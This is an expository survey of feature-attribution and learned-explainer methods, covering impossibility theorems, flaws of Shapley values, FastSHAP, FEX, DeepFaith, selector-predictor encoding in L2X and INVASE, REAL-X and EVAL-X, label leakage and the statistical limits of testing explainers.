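*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this reading is unsafe. It considers a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a radiologist might ask whether the model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

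The theorem treats such a question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose. *Specificity* is the probability of choosing "rises" when the output does rise, and *sensitivity* is the probability of choosing "falls" when it does fall. Both are worst-case figures, computed for whichever model gives the user the lowest probability of being right. For every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and every rule for reading its scores,

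$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets ½ for each, and one who always answers "falls" gets 0 and 1. Both reach a total of 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here.

A model with a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare four functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at ½ | Output at 1 | Behaviour near 1 | Score |
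|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ | 1 | rises | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | flat | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1½ | 1 | falls | 1 |
| D | 1 | ½ | 1 | rises | 0 |

Each function is a straight line between the listed points. With only one feature, completeness means the score must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. A, B and C therefore get the same score, although they behave differently near the input. D gets a different score from A, although they are identical from ½ upwards. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because a feature whose effect is added to the effects of the others must get the score it would get alone.

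Function D also shows that a model can use a feature whose score is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The scores alone cannot support that conclusion.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions like those in the table, which combine any local behaviour with different behaviour further away. Networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and their scores do reveal the local behaviour.

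### What the theorem leaves open

Because specificity and sensitivity are worst-case figures, one pair of models is enough to prove the theorem. The theorem does not show that attributions are uninformative about the networks people actually train, since training might rarely produce anything like function C.

Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. They prove that errors are common even in a very simple family of models. Take $f(x)=ax^2-x$ at the input $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline that is $0.8$ or $-0.8$ with equal probability. The score is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$, so their signs disagree when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31 per cent of the time. Their general result puts the figure between 25 and 50 per cent. (It needs baseline values that average zero, a condition missing from the proposition as stated.)

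They also ran experiments with ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples, then changed individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range to see how the output responded. They tested whether the attributions predicted that raising a feature would raise the output, and whether they predicted that the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the most widely used software for estimating Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

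The success of plain gradients is a difficulty for the axiomatic approach, which had ruled them out. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can achieve perfect specificity and sensitivity for questions about a small enough neighbourhood. It fails completeness because it contains no information about the distant baseline, but a user asking about small changes doesn't need that information.

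The theorem also does not rule out direct testing. A user can check whether the output reacts to a feature by changing the feature and running the model again. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, enough runs make the answer as reliable as the user likes. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful reaction more than 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so this method can check a specific suspicion but is impractical as a general explanation of a 512-token text.

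The scores in the table are correct: each measures exactly how far the output moved between the baseline and the input. They mislead only a user who takes them to measure the effect of small changes. A perfect student of Integrated Gradients would also give A, B and C the same score.

### A decisive feature with a Shapley score of zero

Another criticism concerns sufficiency. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, checked how well the SHAP software approximated exact Shapley values on small classifiers. SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. They then found problems with the exact values too.

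Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that fixes the prediction, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. Their example has two features, each of which is 0 or 1. When $x_1=1$, the model outputs 1, whatever $x_2$ is. When $x_1=0$, it outputs $-½$ if $x_2=0$ and $1½$ if $x_2=1$. For the input $(1,1)$, $x_1$ alone fixes the output at 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

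The Shapley values here average the model over all values of the missing features, treating each as equally likely:

| Features known | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | ¾ |
| $x_1$ | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1¼ |
| both | 1 |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the average from ¾ to 1, a gain of ¼. If it comes second, it lowers the average from 1¼ to 1, a loss of ¼. Its Shapley value is therefore 0. Similarly, $x_2$ raises the average by ½ when it comes first and leaves it unchanged when it comes second, so its value is ¼. All the credit goes to $x_2$, even though $x_1$ alone decides the output.

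The result breaks none of the axioms. The scores add up to ¼, the difference between 1 and ¾. The dummy axiom doesn't apply to $x_2$, because the model uses it when $x_1=0$. The scores correctly measure how much the expected output changes, on average, as each value becomes known. They don't measure which features settle the output, so a reader who takes a score of zero to mean "made no difference" will look at the wrong feature.

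*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, so the problem is not limited to tiny examples. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes continuous models with the same problem. These are existence proofs, so they do not show how often the problem affects large networks.

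### Repairing the game

In game theory, the *characteristic function* assigns a payoff to each set of players. In explanation, the players are features and the payoff is usually the average output. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) attributes the misleading scores entirely to this choice of payoff. On that view, the scores can be fixed by changing the payoff without changing Shapley's formula.

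Létoffé and colleagues propose a payoff of 1 for any set of features that determines the prediction and 0 for any other set. In the example, $x_1$ alone has a payoff of 1, $x_2$ alone has 0, and both together have 1. Whichever feature is added first, $x_1$ adds 1 and $x_2$ adds 0, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this payoff, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

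The new scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they no longer show whether a feature pushed the output up or down, or by how much. They are also harder to compute. The same paper shows that computing them is NP-hard even for some classes of circuit whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known or expected for those classes.

Another change takes less computation. It keeps the averaging but replaces the model's output with 1 where it matches the prediction being explained and 0 elsewhere. In a test on six small decision trees, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. But the change does not guarantee this result in general, because the original counterexamples included models with only two possible outputs.

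For larger models, the same group has built nuSHAP, which estimates the repaired scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks only a sample of inputs and counts a set of features as sufficient if none of them contradicts it. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasizes the top few features. The average overlap was 0.00 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.84 for the small iris dataset, so their conclusion that the two rankings are essentially unrelated is fair for MNIST but not for iris. A low overlap shows only that the two definitions of importance differ in practice, and someone training a student would have to decide which one to teach it.

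### Baselines and missing features

The choice of payoff includes a decision about what to do with features that are absent. Moving the baseline changed the Integrated Gradients scores for $x_1x_2$ from $(½,½)$ to $(0,1)$, and Shapley values are just as sensitive. The two-feature model above gives four different answers for the same input:

| How absent features are filled in | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
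|---|---|---|
| averaged over all values | 0 | ¼ |
| set to the baseline $(0,0)$ | ½ | 1 |
| set to the baseline $(0,1)$ | −½ | 0 |
| set to the baseline $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 |

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports early experiments in which baselines looked even more problematic than averaging. The second row is consistent with that, since the irrelevant feature gets twice the score of the relevant one. But in the third row $x_2$ gets zero and $x_1$ gets a nonzero score, as the critics would want. The outcome therefore depends on the baseline, and there is no general rule for choosing one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, but many inputs may meet that condition. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with every feature at its minimum. They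 see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge about the model and data.

When features are correlated, the attributions also depend on how the method fills in missing features. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input $(1,1)$, if the method fills in missing features independently of the known ones, $x_1$ gets ½ and $x_2$ gets 0. If it fills them in with values that fit the known ones, then knowing $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$, and each feature gets ¼. The second approach breaks the dummy axiom because it gives $x_2$ credit even though the model ignores it.

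Filling in features independently, however, creates combinations such as $(0,1)$ that never occur in the data, and a network's outputs on such inputs may be meaningless. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) therefore make the second approach the default in *FastSHAP*, a learned explainer that trains without a teacher. It fills in missing features using a *surrogate*, a separate network that learns to predict the target model's output from a partly masked input. Jethani and colleagues describe the resulting scores as reflecting the information a feature carries rather than its role in the model's formula. Any error in the surrogate becomes a systematic error in the scores.

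FastSHAP was trained on data from a bank's marketing campaign with three ways of removing features: the surrogate, independent filling and a fixed baseline. It approximated the matching Shapley values well each time, and sampling methods needed 200 to 1,000 times as many model runs to be as accurate. A learned explainer can thus reproduce Shapley values under any of these definitions of removal, but a high accuracy score does not show whether the definition suits the user's question.

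### What imitation does to the axioms

The axioms are proved for the exact formulas for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. In practice, the teachers approximate these formulas, but they still satisfy some axioms exactly. If a model ignores a feature, the gradient with respect to that feature is zero at every point on the line, so even a 20-point Integrated Gradients sum gives the feature a score of exactly zero. Shapley sampling with a fixed baseline also gives it exactly zero, because switching the feature on never changes the output. Each sampled order starts at the baseline and ends at the input, so its scores add up exactly to the change in output.

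A student has no such structure, because training only makes its scores close to the labels on average. If its scores for an input with $d$ features lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the exact ones, an ignored feature could have a score as large as $\varepsilon$. The sum of the scores could be wrong by as much as $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, which is about 23 times $\varepsilon$ for a text of 512 tokens. The distance $\varepsilon$ may be large on inputs where the student does badly.

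Completeness is the easiest axiom to restore. FastSHAP computes how far the student's total is from the correct one and spreads the difference evenly over the features:

$$s_i^{\text{new}}(x)=s_i(x)+\frac1d\Big(F(x)-F(x')-\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j(x)\Big).$$

The correction adds almost no computation, since the user normally already has the prediction $F(x)$ and needs to compute the output at a fixed baseline only once. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes that FastSHAP needs this step because its training objective is biased without it.

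Suppose the exact scores for three features are $(0.65, 0.25, 0)$ and the model ignores the third. The student gives $(0.50, 0.20, 0.05)$. Its scores add up to 0.75 instead of 0.90, so each feature receives a third of the missing 0.15:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (ignored) | Sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Student | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.0275 |
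| Student after the correction | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0200 |

The scores now have the right sum, which restores one axiom, and the total squared error has fallen. But the score of the ignored feature has doubled, which makes the violation of another axiom worse.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases the total squared error. The score vectors with the right sum form a flat surface, and the correction moves the student's vector to the nearest point on it. The exact scores lie on the same surface, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total squared error falls by exactly the square of the missing amount, divided by $d$. Here that is $0.15^2/3=0.0075$. Individual scores can still get worse.

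The correction helps less as the number of features grows. With $d$ features, if the errors on different features are independent and equally large, it removes on average only $1/d$ of the squared error. In FastSHAP's tests on census data with 12 features, correcting a trained explainer's outputs reduced their average distance from the exact scores from 0.0501 to 0.0406. On bankruptcy data with 96 features, the distance barely changed, from 0.0408 to 0.0407. Applying the correction during training as well reduced the distances to 0.0229 and 0.0295. Jethani and colleagues also tried penalizing wrong sums during training, which encourages completeness without ensuring it, but this generally made the scores less accurate.

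Before the correction, a user can also use the missing amount to detect an inaccurate explanation. If the sum is wrong by 0.15 on three features, the student's scores must be at least $0.15/\sqrt3\approx0.09$ away from the exact ones. The correction makes every sum right, even for the worst explanations, so a user who sees only the corrected scores cannot make this check. Even before the correction, a right sum does not show that the scores are accurate. For example, the scores $(0, 0.25, 0.65)$ have the right sum but are badly wrong.

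Restoring the dummy axiom requires knowing which features the model ignores. An engineer who knows that the model never uses the third feature can set its score to zero and spread the remaining difference of 0.20 over the other two. This gives $(0.60, 0.30, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.005. Without that knowledge, the engineer would have to show that the feature doesn't affect the output for any input, and changing its value a few times can reveal an effect but cannot rule one out.

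Symmetry works similarly. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a student might give 0.6 and 0.4 where the exact scores are ½ each. If an engineer knows that the features are interchangeable, averaging the two scores makes them equal and cannot increase the squared error. Sampling only a few orders can violate symmetry too, because a single order gives all the credit for $x_1x_2$ to one feature. Sampling more orders brings the scores together, whereas running the student again returns the same 0.6 and 0.4.

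Linearity concerns several models at once. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives ensembles, whose output is a weighted average of several models' outputs, as the case where the axiom is desirable. If each member has its own student, adding up the students' scores with the ensemble's weights satisfies the axiom by construction. A new student trained on the whole ensemble would generally give different scores.

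Implementation invariance is the hardest property to restore. The 2021 students began as copies of their classifiers' encoders, so two classifiers with identical outputs but different internal weights would give their students different starting points. Yang and colleagues showed through retraining that the random seed also matters. Starting every student from the same weights with the same seed would remove both differences, provided the teacher's labels were also identical.

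A student can therefore be relied on to satisfy an axiom only if its designers build it in or someone checks it for each output. Completeness can be built in or checked with a subtraction. Dummy and symmetry require facts about the target model that may be unavailable for a large network. Linearity and implementation invariance cannot be checked from a single explanation, because they relate explanations of different models.

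## Explainers trained without a teacher

Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2025) write in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* that the performance of learned explainers is "inherently capped" by the explanations they imitate. Taken literally, this is the ceiling reading, which is false, but a student does learn its teacher's label bias, so training without a teacher could still help. Such an explainer trains on an *objective*, a formula that scores any explanation of any input, and learns to produce the highest-scoring explanations.

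### FastSHAP's loss

FastSHAP is the easiest of these explainers to assess, because its objective has a known optimum. Ideally, the scores of the features in any set $S$ would add up to the change in output when the model receives only those features. Usually no list of scores can do this for every set. Shapley values come closest in a weighted least-squares sense, among scores whose total equals the full change in output. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for each input. Jethani and colleagues turned it into a loss for a network with outputs $s_i(x)$:

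$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(f(x_S)-f(x_\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}s_i(x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $f(x_\varnothing)$ is the output with no features present. Each training step draws an input and a random set of features, runs the model on the features in that set, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. Very small and very large sets are drawn most often. With 12 features, for example, the set is about three times as likely to contain one feature as six.

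For the toy model $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, only the sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ enter the loss, because the weighting leaves out the empty set and the full set. The output is 0 for both, so the loss is the average of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$. Without a constraint on the sum, the loss is lowest at $(0,0)$, which is wrong. Among scores that add up to 1, it is lowest at $(½,½)$, the Shapley values. FastSHAP's sum correction turns $(0,0)$ into $(½,½)$ by adding ½ to each score. The correction works whether it is applied during training or only afterwards, but the image experiments did not use it.

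Jethani and colleagues prove that if the scores have the right sum, a flexible enough network with enough data reaches its lowest loss at the exact Shapley values. A perfect student of an unbiased Shapley teacher would give the same scores. FastSHAP therefore avoids the teacher's computation but keeps the weaknesses of Shapley values, which can give a decisive feature a score of zero.

On CIFAR-10, training took 694 minutes, after which the network explained 1,000 images in about two seconds. KernelSHAP at its default settings took 454 minutes for the same images, so the network saves time overall after about 1,500 explanations. On ImageNette, it does so after about 135. The 2021 student for SNLI needed over 100,000 explanations to make up for its training time.

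### An explainer trained by reward

The explainer by Pan and colleagues, called FEX, gives each patch of an image a probability of being kept. During training, it draws random sets of patches with these probabilities, runs the target model on each set and computes a reward:

$$c(S)=\frac{f(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

The reward is high when a few patches are enough for a confident prediction. The *policy gradient*, a reinforcement learning technique, then makes sets of patches with above-average rewards more likely. After training, the probabilities serve as the attribution.

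Pan and colleagues define the ideal score of a feature as the total reward of all the sets that contain it, and they maximize the expected reward to approximate these scores. The two goals can conflict. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 with only feature 1, 0.5 with only feature 2 and 0.9 with both. The rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so the ideal scores are 1.05 and 0.95, which are nearly equal. But the expected reward is highest if the explainer always keeps feature 1 and never feature 2, which gives scores of 1 and 0.

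Other terms in the loss probably keep the trained network away from this extreme. One of them ties the average score for each class to the probability that the target model gives that class. Without this term, FEX did worse on both masking tests, so its performance doesn't come from the reward alone.

The main experiment explained a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In the masking tests, the team removed patches step by step and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy:

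| Measure | FEX, 1.3 million training images | FEX, 50,000 | FastSHAP, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored patches removed first (lower is better) | 0.322 | 0.357 | 0.459 |
| Lowest-scored patches removed first (higher is better) | 0.730 | 0.689 | 0.708 |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.817 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Mean average precision | 0.894 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| Overlap with the object | 0.659 | 0.469 | 0.481 |

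FEX did better than FastSHAP on all five measures when it was trained on the full training set, but on only two when both methods had the same amount of training data. Pan and colleagues found FastSHAP too slow to train on all the images, so FEX has a practical advantage. But the comparison can't show that a teacher limited FastSHAP's performance, because FastSHAP has no teacher. Pan and colleagues describe it as relying on labels from SHAP, but its loss does not use them.

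The last three measures compare the attribution with an object's outline, so they measure plausibility more than faithfulness. If a classifier recognized boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and score badly.

### DeepFaith

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes its training objective from existing tests of faithfulness. Several of these tests remove groups of features and measure how well each group's total score correlates with the resulting change in the output. DeepFaith trains an explainer to maximize this correlation.

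The paper proves that an explanation with the highest possible correlation for every collection of groups would also be optimal on ten common measures of faithfulness. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and for some simple models it does not. Suppose that feature 2 adds 0.5 to the output, features 1 and 3 together add 0.8 but only when both are present, and the output is capped at 1. Removing feature 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and removing feature 2 lowers it only to 0.8, so feature 1 needs the higher score. But removing features 1 and 3 leaves 0.5, while removing features 2 and 3 leaves 0, so feature 2 needs the higher score. No list of scores meets both requirements, so training can only find a compromise.

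DeepFaith also learns from teachers. For images, these are 14 existing explanation methods. After removing near-duplicate explanations, DeepFaith keeps only those that pass a threshold on all ten measures. Training starts with imitation of these explanations and gradually shifts to the correlation objective.

The team tested DeepFaith on 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and tables, and ranked it against existing methods on each of the ten measures. Its average rank across the measures was the best for ten combinations and tied for best for the other two. That average ranged from 1.8 on the tables to 4.4 on two of the ImageNet tasks, where there were 15 methods. The conference version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), claims to outperform all earlier methods on all measures. The 2025 results are weaker than that, since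 a method that came first on every measure would have an average rank of 1.

*DeepFaith* also compares explainers trained on the labels alone with explainers trained on the objective alone. Across two image tasks and one text task, those trained on the objective alone did worse in 28 of 30 comparisons. On one ImageNet task, their correlation was −0.05 on the measure most like the objective, so the training had failed to achieve its own goal. But on a small table of health data, training on the objective alone gave better results on eight of the ten measures. At least for large inputs, the teachers' labels seem to give the network a starting point that is hard to reach by training on the objective alone.

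### How a selector can encode the answer

Other objectives ask whether a few features are enough to recover the output. L2X and INVASE do this with two networks. A *selector* sees the whole input and picks some features, and a *predictor* sees only those features and predicts the class. The two networks train together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x_S)-\lambda|S|\big],$$

where $q(y\mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class $y$, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each selected feature. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance. The class can be the true label or the target model's output.

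*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which predates FastSHAP, shows that under this objective the selector can predict the answer itself and encode it for the predictor in its choice of features. The selected features can therefore suffice for an accurate prediction without being informative in themselves.

In a simple example, each image has four pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 are each black or white at random, and the class is "same" if they match and "different" if they don't. Pixels 3 and 4 are always black, so their values carry no information about the class. But if the selector picks pixel 3 whenever the class is "same" and pixel 4 whenever it is "different", the predictor can learn this code and always be right, even though the pixel it sees is always black.

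With $\lambda=0.1$, the objective has these values:

| Selected pixels | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| pixel 3 for "same", pixel 4 for "different" | −0.10 | −0.79 |
| pixels 1 and 2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| none | −0.69 | −0.69 |

In the middle column, the code scores higher than the honest explanation because it uses one pixel instead of two. A predictor trained on random subsets does not learn to associate pixel 3 with "same". Given only that pixel, it assigns each class a probability of ½, which contributes $\log ½\approx-0.69$ to the score. With this predictor, the honest explanation scores best.

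Jethani and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty like INVASE's never selects more than one feature. If the class is uncertain, the selection can also encode how uncertain the class is, because $d$ features allow $2^d$ selections and each can stand for a different set of class probabilities.

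L2X learned such a code on MNIST, where it classified images of handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from one selected pixel out of 784.

The selector can also leave out a feature that matters for every input. Suppose feature 11 determines whether the output depends on group A or group B of the other features. The selector can pick whichever group applies, and the predictor infers the value of feature 11 from the group it receives, so the selector doesn't need to include feature 11. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of dying. An explanation from a joint selector could show the scan or the X-ray and omit the blood test.

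### REAL-X and EVAL-X

REAL-X applies the remedy in the table's last column by training its predictor on random subsets of features, keeping each feature with probability ½ regardless of the input. The selector learns to pick features from which this predictor predicts accurately, but the predictor never adapts to the selector, so the two cannot develop a code in which the choice of features conveys the prediction.

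EVAL-X is a separate network for testing explainers. It is also trained on random subsets of features, and it predicts the class from the features an explainer has selected. A common alternative is to retrain a predictor on the explainer's own selections, but that predictor could learn the code too.

To check that any improvement came from separate training, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, a joint method with the same optimization procedure as REAL-X. The results on MNIST were:

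| Explainer | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X had the highest accuracy with its own predictor and the lowest with EVAL-X, where it did little better than guessing among ten digits. The joint methods failed in a similar way on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. They reached at least 73 per cent accuracy with their own predictors but only 52 to 54 per cent with EVAL-X.

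Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. This is evidence that REAL-X's explanations make sense to doctors, but the radiologists could not tell whether the network had used the same regions.

A third experiment used synthetic data in which one feature decided which group of other features mattered. REAL-X selected this feature every time, while the joint methods selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. REAL-X also picked more irrelevant features than INVASE did. On one dataset, 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

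### Label leakage

An explanation can also overstate the evidence for a class without using any code. Most attribution methods, including FastSHAP, explain one class at a time and give low scores to features that count against that class. Someone who sees only the highest-scored features will therefore miss the evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call this *label leakage* in *Don't be fooled* (2023). In their hypothetical example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and the probability of readmission given the note is 55 per cent. Leaving "denies" out of the explanation could make the probability look like 80 per cent.

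The paper proves that when a method explains the true class, the features it selects can predict that class better than the whole input does. On average, this cannot happen when the explanation depends only on the input, as it does when the method explains the class the model predicts. For a particular input, though, even such an explanation can make the prediction look more certain than it is.

To reduce the problem, the researchers changed the objective. In their FastSHAP-KL, a set of features is valuable if it keeps the probabilities of all the classes close to what they are for the full input. "Denies" then gets credit for lowering the probability of readmission to its proper level. They compared the two versions on three medical datasets, measuring the average log-likelihood of the true class as they revealed the highest-scored features first. Higher is better, and FastSHAP explained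 the predicted class:

| Dataset | FastSHAP | FastSHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.088 | −0.075 |
| Retinal images | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.627 | −0.634 |

The new objective helped on two datasets and made little difference on the third. REAL-X, which also considers all the classes, had the best result on the heart recordings but one of the worst on the retinal images. The researchers could not get it to train on the discharge summaries.

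Jethani and colleagues still recommend explaining a single class when that class is the same for every input, for example to find which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. Leakage is also less of a risk when users see all the scores with their signs, because they can then see that "denies" has a negative score.

### Scores on the measure an explainer optimizes

The faithfulness of an explainer trained without a teacher depends on both the measure it optimizes and how close training comes to the optimum. FastSHAP gives exact Shapley values at its optimum. Real training falls short of the optimum, which can make explanations less faithful or more faithful. DeepFaith's objective, used alone on large inputs, produced worse explanations than imitation did. L2X and INVASE have a flawed optimum, since in theory they should never have selected the feature that decided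 which group of features mattered. INVASE sometimes did select it, which its critics attribute to incomplete training. If they are right, better training would have made INVASE's explanations worse.

A high score on the optimized measure therefore shows that training succeeded, but, as L2X's 96 per cent illustrates, it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A low score is more informative, because it shows that the explainer failed to learn its own objective. The same caution applies to *OPeX*, a recent system that generates explanations in words. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* trains it to help users predict a model's behaviour and reports that its explanations are more faithful in this sense than those of existing methods.

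Using a separate test network or several measures only partly makes an explainer's test independent of its training. EVAL-X is a different network from REAL-X's predictor, but both learn the same task from the same kind of random subsets. DeepFaith is tested on ten measures, but these include the one closest to its training objective, and all ten were used to select its training labels.

EVAL-X can also give high scores to explanations that describe the model badly. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took a film-review classifier's prediction and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. They used no other information about the classifier. With 50 highlighted words, EVAL-X recovered the true label in 91.7 per cent of reviews, compared with the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5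 per cent. EVAL-X catches arbitrary codes like the black pixels, but it gives these words a high score because they predict the label, even though they don't show how the classifier reached its answer. A learned explainer that relied on global priors could do well in the same way.

Hsia and colleagues found a different weakness in *comprehensiveness*, the drop in a model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. They gave the classifier an extra component that detects texts with missing words and changes the output only for those texts. Predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same, but the average comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, more than any real explanation method had scored on the unmodified classifier. An explainer cannot alter its target model in this way, but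 DeepFaith and FEX both learn from the target model's outputs on inputs with missing parts, which may differ greatly from its behaviour on complete inputs.

The best evidence for REAL-X comes from the generated data, because the researchers wrote the rule behind it and knew which features mattered. They could therefore check the explanations against that rule without relying on a predictor to judge them. However, the test used only 11 features and did not check the explanations against the workings of a trained network.

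## Why a good test score does not vouch for the next input

Any test of an explainer's fidelity or faithfulness covers a limited number of inputs, and users will ask for explanations of others. Schwarzenberg and colleagues claim that there is generally no exact guarantee on new data. A short argument shows that they are right about worst-case guarantees.

### Two students with the same test score

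Suppose a developer tests a student on 1,000 film reviews and finds that its scores are always close to the teacher's. A second student could give the same scores on those reviews but reverse the sign of every score on all other texts. Any measure computed from the test would be the same for both students, even though the second is badly wrong on all other texts. A good result on 1,000 reviews therefore doesn't guarantee that a student is accurate on every input.

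A larger test has the same weakness unless it includes every possible input. Testing every input is feasible for very small models, such as the six decision trees whose 112 possible inputs Létoffé and colleagues checked. For texts of 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, the number of possible inputs has 2,293 digits.

The argument shows that a guarantee about new inputs needs some assumption besides the test results. The usual assumption is that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Another is that the student's and teacher's outputs both change only slightly between similar inputs. The argument does not show that real students fail on new inputs, because ordinary training would not produce the second student.

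### Failure rates from random tests

Suppose the developer draws the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs that users will submit. Let $p$ be the share of those inputs on which the student fails, where "fails" might mean that its error exceeds a chosen limit. The chance that $n$ random tests include no failures is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If the failure rate $p$ is above about 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is below 5 per cent. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. This statistical guarantee requires no assumptions about how the student or the target model works, but it still allows up to about 3,000 failures per million explanations.

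Lower failure rates take much more computation to establish, because every test requires a run of the teacher. The last column below uses the 184 seconds that Yang and colleagues measured for Shapley sampling on one restaurant review:

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Failures still possible per million | Teacher's time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 51 hours |
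| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 64 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 17 years |

The failures may also be concentrated in one kind of input. If that kind makes up 1 input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs contains none of them with probability $0.9999^{1000}\approx0.90$. A service that explains a million decisions will receive about 100 such inputs, and the student could be wrong on every one. A developer who suspects a weakness, say on reviews of westerns, can test the student on 1,000 of those reviews. Nobody can design such a test for a weakness they haven't thought of, and a random test is likely to miss it if it is this rare.

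This matters to someone who receives a single explanation. A rate of 0.3 per cent is an average over everyone, but the rate for people with the same unusual combination of features could be 100 per cent.

### What an average error can hide

Papers on learned explainers usually report an average error rather than a failure rate. If the mean error is 0.01, the error can still be 0.1 or more on up to 10 per cent of inputs. Errors are never negative, so a larger share would push the mean above 0.01. An explainer with an error of 0.01 on every input has the same mean as one with an error of 1 on one input in a hundred and no error on the rest.

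An average error would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones, so *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) instead counts the explanations whose error exceeds a limit.

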